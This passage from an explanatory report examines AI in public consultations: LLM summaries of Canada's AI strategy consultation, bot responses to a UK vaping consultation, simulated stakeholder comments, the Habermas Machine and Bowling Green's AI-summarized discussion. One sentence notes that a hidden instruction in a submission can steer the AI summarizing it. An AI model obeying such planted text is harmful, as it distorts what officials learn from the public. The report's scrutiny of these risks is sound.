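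Teresa Scassa, another law professor at Ottawa, noticed that the tone changes in the conclusion, where ISED reports a "general consensus" that public trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, supported by certification, audits and AI literacy. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, she argues that without a binding framework these tools amount to self-regulation. She describes ISED's finding as "a rather convenient consensus around where the government was likely heading". The conclusion keeps one firm demand, for strict liability laws, but omits the demands for penalties and strict regulation of generative AI.

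The demand for strict regulation was therefore still there after the sorting and disappeared later. An official may have cut it, or a model may have left it out when summarizing the chapters. Nobody outside ISED can tell which happened from the text alone, because ISED didn't mark which sentences the models wrote.

The drafts would largely show how the dispute over regulation dropped out of the summary. If the pipeline's output mentioned penalties and the published conclusion doesn't, a person removed them. Without the drafts, researchers could give the same four models the expert reports and ask several times for a summary, with no other instructions. If the dispute is missing every time, the models alone could explain its absence. Researchers could also check whether the summaries ISED wrote before it had LLMs leave out disagreement to the same extent. If they do, AI has mainly made such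 summaries faster to produce.

All three probably contributed. A ministry that expects a bland report has little reason to correct a model that writes one.

### What publication made possible

The critics depended on material that ISED had chosen to publish. The open-data record, ISED (2026), dates the file of public answers to 2 February, the same day as the summary. Geist wrote that only the expert reports were available, so the file was evidently easy to miss.

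Scassa gives ISED credit for this. Researchers often have to make an access-to-information request and wait, but here they could test the summary at once. Scassa thinks immediate publication should be standard practice, and suspects governments have already used generative AI on other consultations without saying so. Such openness encourages work like Mahajan's audit of the official summaries.

In an interview with Karadeglija (2025) for *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy*, Scassa called AI valid for finding themes, detecting letter-writing campaigns and judging whether comments were positive or negative. But Scassa saw a danger that a system might handle polished industry submissions differently from passionate ones by people afraid for their jobs. Scassa later added that a technical account of the method can make a summary look more objective than it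 is.

ISED and Solomon both said the work complied with guidance from the Treasury Board, which sets rules for how federal departments operate. This defence is reasonable but limited, because ISED didn't explain which requirements applied or who had checked compliance. When BetaKit asked how the ministry had weighted the answers, a spokesperson for Solomon pointed to the summary and the data file, and said the government was continuing to strengthen its engagement with underrepresented groups.

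The spokesperson had a point, since anyone can now count the answers in the file. But the question was what ISED did with those answers. BetaKit had to compile its own word lists, which suggests that the file doesn't include the themes the pipeline assigned. A reader who doubts a sentence in the summary has to search 64,600 answers for its basis, while a user of the European dashboard can go straight to the quotations. ISED could fix much of this by publishing the themes next to the answers, since the pipeline has already produced them.

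ISED removed respondents' names before publishing their answers, but Attard-Frost points out that the file still contains jobs, employers and personal stories that could identify people. Respondents also could not opt out of having their answers given to the LLMs. On the day of release, an opposition MP moved that the ministry hand over the names of everyone who had sent a submission, and the committee postponed the decision. People who criticize their employer in a consultation need to know beforehand what the government will publish.

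### The groups that stayed away

Some critics boycotted ISED's consultation. In BCCLA's open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*, organizations including Amnesty International and Women's Shelters Canada asked the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, appoint a more representative task force and rewrite the survey. Until then, they would not take part in what they saw as an attempt to claim public legitimacy for a decision already made. At least one signatory, the digital rights group OpenMedia, sent a submission anyway and repeated the criticism in it.

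The organizers ran their own People's Consultation on AI from January to March 2026. ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* invited anything from the results of neighbourhood discussions to detailed expert analysis. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that the results went to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March. The covering email, which appears in Marita's *Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI* (2026), explained that these views were missing from the October consultation because of protest and a lack of capacity.

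Sixty-five submissions are few compared with 11,300, although some of them came from group discussions. Adding them to BetaKit's count would hardly change the percentages. ISED's summary already covered many of their subjects, such as privacy, copyright and the environment. The more serious loss may be the arguments that ISED didn't ask for. For example, a group of Vancouver parents objected that public debate treats AI as inevitable.

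The boycott also had drawbacks for the groups. ISED could still announce record participation, and its summary doesn't mention the protest. The 30 March delivery came a day before the end of the quarter in which Solomon had planned to publish the strategy.

### What reached the strategy

The strategy appeared on 4 June 2026. Prime Minister of Canada (2026) described it as built on extensive national consultations. In ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Solomon called it "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". Nobody seems to have systematically compared the strategy with the submissions, and Solomon's claim is very hard to test because the consultation summary gives no numbers.

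Respondents and experts both asked for computing facilities under Canadian control, wider AI training and more government purchasing from Canadian companies, and the strategy promises all of these. According to ISED's summary, respondents also wanted a "cautious, sovereignty-focused approach", but the strategy calls for urgency and aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Many respondents gave their distrust as a reason for caution, whereas the strategy describes low trust as a constraint on adoption.

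Critics quoted by The Logic (2026) thought the strategy put too much weight on adoption and too little on safety, and most of its safeguards lacked detail or were due later. Stand.earth's *Canada's AI strategy falls short on protecting communities* (2026) criticised the strategy for failing to address the effects of data centres on water, air and energy bills. ISED's own summary had recorded worries about data centres' energy and water use.

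The government was entitled to choose faster adoption anyway, just as Scottish ministers were entitled to keep their plan for Botox. But the Scottish Government published the percentage of respondents who disagreed and explained why it was going ahead. Solomon told Canadians in his message that the strategy reflected their voices, which did not answer anyone who had asked the government to slow down.

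ISED's next AI consultation ran for two months, from 23 July to 23 September 2026. According to ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), one of the consultation's five subjects was how to identify AI-generated content.

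## Responses no member of the public wrote: the British vaping consultation and simulated stakeholders

Critics of the Canadian consultation argued over how a ministry had summarized people's answers. In a British vaping consultation two years earlier, about three-quarters of the responses apparently hadn't come from people at all. Officials caught them, partly because they were very crude. LLMs can now write far more convincing submissions, and researchers have begun asking them to comment on proposals in the role of a trade union or a small firm.

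### Ninety thousand ticks against one proposal

The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), the UK's health ministry, ran the British consultation for eight weeks from 12 October 2023. It proposed banning shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. It also asked about ways to stop children vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. People responding to the consultation paper, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* (2023), could tick a box for each question and explain their answer in up to 300 words.

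The Department of Health and Social Care received 118,756 responses. It classed 90,835 of them (76%) as fraudulent submissions from bots and analysed the other 27,921. Of the remaining respondents who answered the question on disposable vapes, 79.6% wanted restrictions and 18% didn't. The UK government had published these figures by early 2024 in *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024).

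The press began covering the story in October 2026, when Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a study of the bots in the journal *Tobacco Control*. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls the study the first documented evidence of such interference in a formal public health consultation.

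Maani and Gilmore used a freedom of information request to find out what the bots had sent. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives the fullest account of the results. None of the 90,835 responses contained written text. All but two answered only three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If DHSC had counted them, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions.

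The bots could therefore have reversed the count, but they gave no reasons for their answers. Ministers who judged the proposal on the arguments could have ignored all 90,835 of them, just as Scottish ministers went against a majority on Botox. In practice the count mattered too. The government called the case for a ban "finely balanced" and cited the widespread support among respondents. It would have found that much harder to write if four in five respondents had appeared to oppose the ban.

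Several reports, including Bowthorpe's *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (2026), said that AI had produced the responses. Bot Mutiny points out that Maani and Gilmore's paper doesn't say what technology the senders used. The responses didn't require AI, since a short script could have sent the same few ticks over and over. The case is good evidence that somebody wanted to flood a consultation, but it provides very little evidence about what LLMs add.

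Nobody has established who that was. Maani and Gilmore think the scale and the uniform answers suggest a coordinated campaign, but they say they can't name a source or a commercial sponsor from the information they received. They also note that tobacco companies have tried to swamp consultations before. In the earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns.

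### How the department spotted them

DHSC said it treated a response as fraudulent if the data didn't fit the path a person filling in the form would have followed. It added that such responses were often duplicated many times and arrived rapidly from a small number of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

The first test is the stronger one because an online form won't let people skip mandatory questions, so a response that lacks a mandatory answer can't have come through the form in the normal way. The other signs are less conclusive. Everyone in an office or a student hall may share an IP address, and two people who tick the same boxes and write no comments will send identical responses.

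The most worrying possible error is that DHSC mistook a campaign by real people for bots. Suppose a vaping group had put the three questions on its own website, advertised the page on social media and forwarded each visitor's answers to the government automatically. The responses would have bypassed the official form, arrived in bursts from a few addresses and looked the same, so DHSC would have called them bots even though a person had chosen every answer. This probably didn't happen, because a group with 90,000 genuine supporters would have had good reason to protest when DHSC threw out their answers, and no such protest appears in the accounts of the study.

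Wrongly rejecting a modest number of genuine responses wouldn't have changed the result. If all 27,921 remaining respondents answered the question, supporters of restrictions outnumbered opponents by about 17,200. Nearly a fifth of the rejected responses would have had to be genuine for opponents to match supporters in number.

Outsiders can't check how many responses came from bots. DHSC refused the researchers' first request, for all the responses, because of the cost. It then refused to release metadata and demographic data on the bots, citing exemptions for national security and law enforcement. It eventually released only the bots' answers. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since publishing the exact tests used to detect bots would help future senders evade them. But DHSC could let an independent auditor examine the data in confidence, which would be especially useful when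 a department has discarded three-quarters of its responses.

A DHSC spokesperson said the controls had "worked effectively in this case", according to the Mirror's report, quoted in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026). That seems right on the available evidence. Maani worries about the cases nobody notices, because "what we can't catch, we don't know about." A more careful sender could go through the form at a human pace, use thousands of different addresses and have an LLM write something different in every text box. The researchers also warned that consultations with fewer resources may be at greater risk. A town council asking about a bus lane, for example, is unlikely to have anyone who can analyse its web traffic.

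Maani and Gilmore recommend better screening and explicit questions about conflicts of interest. They also mention limits on how many responses one address can send, and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to tell people from software. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos pointed out that every barrier also deters some real people. A puzzle that blind people can't complete would be a poor choice for a consultation about disability benefits.

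Questions about conflicts of interest have a different weakness, because they can penalize honesty. DHSC already required respondents to disclose links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did. The government summarized their views but disregarded them when it set the policy, because of an international treaty on tobacco. A respondent with such links could have avoided this by falsely ticking "no".

### Fake people, real people and campaigns

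People now use "bot" loosely for any response that looks mass-produced. Officials need to distinguish at least four kinds of these responses, because some express a real person's view.

| What arrives | Is there a person who holds the view? | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Automated responses under invented names or none | Not the supposed sender | The count, and any personal stories |
| Responses in the names of real people who never agreed to them | The person exists but may think the opposite | The same, and it misrepresents the person |
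| Campaign responses built on shared text | Usually | The count, which partly reflects the size of a mailing list |
| One person's view, written with an LLM's help | Yes | The details, if the model adds or drops some |

Impersonation in public consultations is older than LLMs. Canadian Government Executive's *Bot armies in public consultations* (2018) described bots that collected personal details from websites and public records so that other bots could pose as real people in official submissions, and said most victims would never find out. The best-known American case is the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that submitted millions in real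 people's names without their consent, and a college student had submitted over seven million opposing the repeal under invented names.

Organized campaigns are different because their supporters usually exist. Davey (2023), in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, reported that 26% of individual vape users' submissions to an Australian consultation about vaping contained text from a tobacco and vaping industry campaign. Many of those people presumably did want to keep their vapes, but the industry could put its arguments to officials through them without declaring its interest.

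Officials don't treat such campaigns consistently. In a Scottish consultation on assisted dying, 3,352 emails with identical or very similar text came from the address of one campaign group, Right to Life. According to The Consultation Institute, the report mentioned the emails but left them out of the count. This is defensible if the report includes the campaign's argument and the number of people behind it. Deleting the emails as spam would be much harder to defend.

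A false accusation of using bots can also silence real people. An opinion column in The Critic describes an EU consultation on vaping taxes in which opponents of the industry suspected bots, and one suggested that the European Commission disregard the results. Clearing The Air, a website that supports vaping as a less harmful alternative to smoking, then used LLMs to analyse the published responses and found little repeated text and no suspicious bursts of submissions. Although the site is not neutral, it was right to ask for evidence before the Commission dismissed anyone's response.

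But its evidence would be weaker today. Repeated text helped identify campaign responses when campaigners copied and pasted. An LLM can write the same argument in a thousand different ways, so varied wording no longer shows that different people wrote the responses.

In 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, considered rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that more than 20,000 comments against the rules had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Agency staff contacted a handful of the supposed senders, and some said they hadn't written anything. The agency's board narrowly rejected the rules.

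Contacting a random sample of the 20,000 people would show roughly how many agreed with the comments sent under their names, which a handful of replies can't do. If 20 out of 200 people disowned their comments, the true share would probably be between 6% and 15%. This check works however well the software writes, but it needs working contact details and people who reply. It would also have cleared the respondents in the EU consultation more convincingly than a search for repeated text.

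Text inside a submission, such as a hidden instruction, can also steer the AI model that officials use to summarize it.

Fake authorship damages some parts of a submission more than others. If an LLM finds an arithmetic error in an agency's cost estimate, an economist can confirm the error no matter who sent the comment. But a shopkeeper's statement that a new refrigerator would cost two months' profit is testimony, which is worthless if the shopkeeper doesn't exist. A count of responses is also worthless if the people counted don't exist. When officials can't tell who wrote the submissions, they can still use the arguments, but they should rely much less on the totals and the personal stories.

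### Asking a model to comment on 558 rules

If an argument can be good whoever wrote it, a government might deliberately ask an LLM for arguments. In *DOCKET*, the best test so far of what it would get, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on American federal rules from 2016 to 2026 and chose 558 proposals that had drawn comments on specific provisions. They gave the proposals to five LLMs, asked how each rule should change, and compared the answers with what people had written.

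Another LLM split every comment, whether written by a person or a model, into separate claims and judged which claims matched. Human annotators who checked samples from each step agreed with that LLM about 95% of the time. As in the tests of Consult, the measures were precision (here, the share of the model's claims that some real commenter had also made) and recall (the share of real commenters' claims that the model had also made).

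Precision was between 18% and 30%. Most of the other claims were on subjects that people had raised but made points that nobody had made. The models matched real comments far more often in style than in substance. Between 65% and 80% of their stylistic features, such as citing market trends, also appeared in real comments on the same proposal. Officials might therefore struggle to detect machine-written comments by their style.

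Low precision isn't necessarily a fault. A claim that no commenter made might be a useful objection that everyone missed. People also differ from one another, and the main results don't show how often one real commenter's claims turn up in the others' comments. A person might not score very highly either. The differences in the kind of claim are more informative:

| Share of claims that | People | GPT-5 mini |
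|---|---|---|
| Recommend modifying the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Oppose it outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Rest on procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Rest on values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Rest on personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

People also concentrated on the parts of a proposal that affected them. They commented on 46% of the provisions in a typical proposal, while the models' claims covered 78% to 99%. GPT-5 mini's responses read like a diligent colleague's notes on a draft, and seldom like comments from someone who stood to lose from it. They included little personal experience, which is a good thing because the model has no shop or workplace to describe.

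Real comments also give agencies text they can use. Among claims that the researchers linked to a provision the agency later modified, about 11% had their wording taken directly into the final rule. Among claims linked to newly added provisions, 26% did. An LLM assigned these labels, and human reviewers confirmed four-fifths of a sample. Some of the overlap may be coincidence, since phrases like "within 30 days" are hard to word differently, but it suggests that commenters supply more than general sentiment.

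### What an assigned role changed

The obvious remedy is to assign the model a role. Spangher and colleagues ran each model seven times, each time in a different role, such as an industry representative, an advocacy organization or an affected individual, and pooled the results.

| Model | Precision, no role | Precision, seven roles | Recall, no role | Recall, seven roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20.5% | 21.0% | 27.0% | 53.8% |
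| GPT-5 mini | 19.6% | 19.8% | 40.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 20.3% | 37.8% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 45.6% |

The roles appear to have raised recall a great deal, but mostly because the models wrote more claims, which gave them more chances to match what people argued. Every model except Llama wrote three to six times as many when it played all seven roles. Precision hardly changed. With all seven roles, GPT-5 anticipated about 60% of what people argued, but four out of five of its claims still matched nothing people had said.

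Spangher and colleagues also measured how often the models agreed with real commenters from different groups when both had made a point about the same thing. Without an assigned role, GPT-5 agreed with industry in 68% of these cases and with labor unions in 61%. GPT-4o mini agreed with government commenters in 68% and with unions in only 38%. Human commenters agreed with one another in 75%.

One reason is that the models rarely raised safety, which was the subject of three-quarters of the unions' claims but only 6% of the models'. On a rule about factory machinery, a union might describe how a guard failed and someone lost a finger, while a model might suggest a clearer deadline for inspection reports. Spangher and colleagues report that the gap persisted even after they told the models to act more like labor advocates. They conclude that assigning a model a role changes its stance much more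 than it changes which real arguments the model makes.

The pooled figures are weaker support for this than they look, because a model that argues for the employer in one run and the union in another will partly cancel itself out. Its average agreement with unions could stay the same even if it played both parts perfectly. The average also wasn't always stable. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with unions in 26% of pairs without a role and in at least 44% with each of the seven roles. The separate attempt with labor advocates is better evidence because it had no employer role to offset the results.

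The models are also old, and the researchers ran the GPT-5 models at a low reasoning setting. A current model at a higher setting, with a few real union submissions as examples, might do much better. The researchers tried giving the model two human comments as examples, or letting it look up facts taken from comments on other rules, but neither closed the gap. The models may also have seen some of these rules and comments in training, an advantage they wouldn't have with an unpublished proposal.

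The results also matter for people who use an LLM to write their own submission. Someone who asks for "a comment on this rule" and signs the result may send polite procedural amendments to a rule they want scrapped. But the models in the test weren't writing for a particular person and had no account of anyone's experience. A nurse who types in what went wrong on the ward last winter and asks for help with the wording gives the model that account. For people who write slowly, or in a second language, such help could decide whether they respond at all.

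### Predicting what citizens would choose

Some researchers go beyond roles, which describe types of people, and try to predict a particular person's views from their earlier answers, an approach often called a digital twin. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested a version of this in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024). They trained LLMs on some of the participants' choices between policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election, then had the models predict the remaining choices.

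The predictions were right 69% to 76% of the time. The models also helped estimate what the whole group preferred. When the researchers had answers from fewer than about 30% to 40% of the participants, adding predicted answers gave a better ranking of the policies than the real answers alone.

This is an easier task than DOCKET's. The Brazilian models had to predict a choice between policies already written, while a commenter has to notice what is wrong with a proposal and explain why. Even a perfect prediction that a citizen would reject a policy leaves out the reason, which officials are supposed to weigh.

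The models also predicted the choices of liberal and college-educated participants significantly better than those of others. One of the main arguments for simulation is that it could represent people who seldom respond to consultations, and people with less education are often among them. If the predictions are worst for these people, adding the predictions to the responses could make the result look more representative than it is.

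### Testing a draft, or replacing a respondent

The strongest argument for simulated respondents is that they could help officials improve a consultation in the weeks before it opens. Officials already try to imagine who will object, usually by asking a colleague. A model can read the whole draft in a minute and produce a hundred possible objections. If it anticipates half of what people will argue, officials can fix some problems before those problems waste respondents' time. At almost no expense, a few dozen simulated respondents might have exposed the faulty question on age limits in Scotland, which ruled out the answer most people wanted.

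At this stage a person reads each objection and keeps only the good ones, so precision of 20% is a nuisance but does little harm. The main risk is complacency. The DOCKET results suggest that a simulated public will seldom reject a proposal outright, so a department could conclude that its plan needs only small amendments. Officials can partly correct for this by asking the model for the best case for abandoning the plan.

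Simulating absent groups is harder to justify. It may remind officials of night-shift workers or people without internet access, and a rough guess about their needs can be better than not considering them. But people are absent for different reasons. The Canadian organizations that boycotted the AI strategy consultation did so because they rejected its terms. If the ministry had asked a model to write their submissions anyway, it would have received a list of plausible concerns about privacy and copyright that left out their objection to the consultation itself. When a department knows which groups are missing, it can usually phone some of their members instead of simulating them.

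The deeper objection is that predicting people's views doesn't give them a say, however accurate the prediction. Suppose a digital twin could predict a beautician's opinion of a licensing scheme with complete accuracy. The beautician would still not have decided whether to speak, chosen what to emphasize or had the chance to change their mind after reading the proposal. They might not even know that the government had attributed an opinion to them. Because nobody asked them, the prediction would give them no additional reason to accept the licence fee.

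A defender of simulation could point out that most people never respond to consultations, so the practical choice is often between a prediction of their views and no response at all. The defender could add that officials, MPs and charities also speak for absent people. But these representatives can meet the people they claim to represent and be told that they are wrong. Members can also resign from a charity that misrepresents them, which simulated members can't do.

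The reply has some force if the only purpose of consultation is to produce better policy, because a prediction can lead officials to a real problem. It has much less force on Lord Wilson's view in the Haringey case, that consultation is a matter of fairness to the people concerned, because officials can't be fair to a resident by consulting a model of that resident.

A department can respect both views by labelling simulated comments, leaving them out of every count, and using each one to form a question for real people. If a simulated union comment includes the claim that an inspection rule would put night crews at risk, it would be useful to ask real night crews whether they expect that to happen.

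## AI systems that run the discussion: the Habermas Machine and Bowling Green

In an ordinary consultation, people send separate submissions to the government and never meet, so nobody learns whether a different wording might have satisfied both supporters and opponents of a ban, for example. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people discuss a question over several sessions, can find this out, but it is expensive and has room for few people. Developers have therefore built AI systems that do part of this work with real participants, such as interviewing them or drafting a position they could share. The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who linked democratic legitimacy to open reasoning among equals.

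### How the machine chooses a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine on 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. The members of a group never spoke to one another. They worked through questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
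2. An LLM reads the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the drafts to show the group.
5. The participants rank those drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each participant privately criticizes the winner.
7. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants rank these too.
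8. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The selection in steps 3 and 4 is a simulated election. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 essay by the machine's developers, gives 32 as a typical number of drafts and the Schulze method as a suitable voting rule. A smaller case shows how it works. Suppose there are three drafts:

- **A:** Lower the voting age to 16 for all elections.
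- **B:** Lower it to 16 for local elections and review the results.
- **C:** Keep it at 18.

| Person | Predicted first choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | A | B | C |
| Ben | A | B | C |
| Carla | C | B | A |
| Dev | C | B | A |
| Ewa | B | A | C |

The rule compares the drafts in pairs. Carla, Dev and Ewa prefer B to A, and Amina, Ben and Ewa prefer B to C, so B wins both comparisons by three to two. B therefore wins overall, although only Ewa likes it best and it would have come last in a count of first choices.

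Sometimes no draft beats all the others, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, counting each chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory. A ranks above B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A. If the LLM had written A twice in slightly different words, the two versions would have split Amina's and Ben's votes in an ordinary election. Under the Schulze method, the extra version doesn't hurt A's chances.

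The result depends heavily on the predictions. If the second model had wrongly predicted that Ewa preferred A to B, A would have won both its contests by three to two. Participants can correct such a mistake when they rank the drafts themselves, but only if B is among the drafts they see.

### Fifty-six to forty-four

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, with one member of each group acting as the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length.

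This is a modest lead over amateurs. The human mediators in this test had no critique round, whereas a professional would ask people what they meant and revise the draft after hearing objections. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no reliable difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The machine's clearest advantage is speed, since it took seconds to write a statement and the human mediators took minutes.

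The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60. The average rose by about eight points. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

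Another 372 people read one another's opinions but received no group statement, and their agreement didn't change. The statement therefore seems to contribute to agreement, but an AI may not need to write it, since the researchers found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

The evidence on dissent is encouraging but narrow. Software placed each opinion and each group statement on a line from agreement to disagreement. On average, 29% of a group held the minority position, and the first statements gave that position a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36. These weights measure only where a statement lies between the two sides, so a statement can score well without meeting the harder standard of fair coverage, which is to include the minority's best argument.

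Tessler and colleagues then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity and other respects. Over three one-hour sessions, support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused these shifts. But the assembly had no expert witnesses and the machine doesn't check facts, so the participants may have moved closer together without becoming better informed.

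### From mediators to representatives

Later researchers have mostly changed the task instead of repeating the experiment. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested AI facilitators in live discussions about dividing money among charities. In one part of the study, groups without a facilitator gained 28.9 points on a measure of consensus, while groups with one kind of AI facilitation gained 26.4. The difference is too small to suggest that the facilitator did harm, but people who could talk to each other evidently didn't need the facilitator to reach agreement. The Habermas Machine's comparison group could only read, which may be why its opinions didn't change.

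A facilitator may be more useful for drawing out what participants know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 414 people worked in small groups to choose the best of several candidates, and each member began with only part of the information. The researchers compared no facilitation, an AI that helped members individually and an AI that addressed the whole group. The AI that addressed the whole group did best at bringing out the facts in favour of the strongest candidate. Such information may be more useful to a public body than agreement, because one resident often knows something that the others and the officials don't.

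*Habermolt* (2026) describes a system that goes further by sending AI representatives to deliberate for people. The reasoning is that a mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Delegation removes that work, but it also removes much of what participation means and makes the predicted outcome less reliable. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave LLM agents the starting answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in 100 groups. The agents reached full consensus far more often than the people had, by 34 to 44 percentage points in the closest comparisons. One reason may be that about a fifth of the people never posted anything, while the agents almost always did. Agreement among the agents also did not indicate whether their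 answer was right.

Agents can also influence the people they talk to. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups of people and AI agents had to agree on how to describe things. A few agents helped the humans converge on human expressions. When agents made up most of the group, consensus was again strong, but it formed around the agents' expressions. People at first resisted wording they thought was AI-generated, then increasingly gave in to pressure to conform. Choosing a description is much less serious than choosing a policy, so this finding is a reason for caution more than a forecast.

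### A county asks what it should become

Warren County in Kentucky used AI differently, to summarize a discussion among residents after it ended. The county has about 150,000 people and is projected to have 233,000 by 2050, according to its *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). To plan for that growth, it worked with a local consultancy and Jigsaw, a Google technology incubator, on a website called What Could BG Be?, where BG stands for the city of Bowling Green. According to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*, the site asked anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. It was open from 14 February to 17 March 2025.

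The discussion ran on Polis, an open-source platform. Participants post short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's, but they can't reply. The software groups people who vote alike and finds the statements that drew the most agreement in each group. Polis used no LLM, but after voting closed, Jigsaw's Sensemaker tool, which runs on Google's Gemini, sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics, measured agreement and produced a public report.

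According to Government Technology, 7,890 people took part. They cast over a million votes on 3,940 ideas. The average participant voted on about 127 ideas, or about 3% of the total, and the average idea received around 250 votes.

About 5% of the county's residents took part. PBS put the turnout at about 10%, but it counted only Bowling Green's residents, and the whole county was invited. Even 5% is remarkable, since Doug Gorman, the county's elected head, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting draws 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. But the 7,890 participants selected themselves, so their million votes can't show what the other 95% think. A website that people must hear about and choose to visit can easily miss the shift workers, single parents and recent immigrants whose needs the county's plan later singled out.

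Gorman said it was gratifying to see "a lot of consensus" on the larger ideas, such as reusing the riverfront, which had over 80% positive feedback, according to the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* This kind of agreement doesn't depend on an AI summary, because residents also found it before LLMs could write one. *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* describes a 2018 Polis exercise in the city in which over 2,000 people found that they agreed about traffic, development and job training.

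The question people were asked is a more likely explanation. People who list their hopes for 2050 don't have to say what they would give up for them. In the 2025 votes, support for bike lanes and trails became more mixed when an idea came with a large tax increase. Strictly speaking, Bowling Green wasn't a consultation, because the county hadn't proposed anything that could leave anyone worse off. Consultation Guru considers AI-assisted discussion well suited to setting a direction but has more doubts about using it for hard choices, where people with very specific interests must be able to take part.

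After the report came out, volunteers in eight groups, on subjects such as housing and tourism, reviewed the results and added ideas of their own. The consultants and a steering committee condensed the groups' recommendations into nine priorities, which they presented to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026. The projects include the riverfront and a coordinated regional story told with a spirit of "oneness". The story sounds more like the work of the volunteer group on storytelling than like something residents asked for. Because the volunteers combined the results with their own ideas, an item's place in the plan doesn't show that the public wanted it.

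Analysts also sorted the residents' ideas for the county's next comprehensive plan, which guides zoning and investment, into those with broad support, those that people generally disliked and those that divided them. This is more useful than a list of favourites because it shows planners which disagreements they still have to settle. MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) called government action on the results the real test. A year later the county had a set of recommendations and a proposal for successive five-year plans, so it is too early to say whether the consultation passed that test.

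Two newer deployments each address a weakness of the Bowling Green exercise. In September 2025, Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organization, launched We the People, a similar discussion across the United States. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* reports that it involved about 2,500 people, with five from every congressional district. Scott Rasmussen, the pollster behind it, said the organizers chose participants at random and made the national sample representative in age, race, party and education. That makes it much better evidence of national opinion than the Bowling Green exercise, though five people are too few to represent a district.

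The other is Dembrane, a Dutch tool used by the cities of Amsterdam and Vienna and in a citizens' assembly in Luxembourg. Participants record their small-group conversations on their phones. The software transcribes them and identifies themes while everyone is still in the room, so participants can tell the organizers if it misrepresents what they said. In Bowling Green, people voted on one another's ideas, but the AI wrote its report after voting had closed, so their million votes don't amount to approval of the report.

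### The AI penalty

Everyone in these projects had agreed to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, studied who would agree. They showed 1,850 people, representative of Germany's adult population, descriptions of tasks involved in running a public discussion. Each person saw six of the twelve tasks, three with an AI in charge and three with a human, then said how interested they would be in joining and how good they expected the discussion to be.

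Both ratings were lower for AI, by 0.30 and 0.29 points, but these effects are small, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. The differences between tasks are more awkward for the developers, because people particularly disliked AI summarizing contributions, structuring arguments and combining opinions, which is what the Habermas Machine and Sensemaker do. They didn't mind AI checking facts, but the Habermas Machine can't do that.

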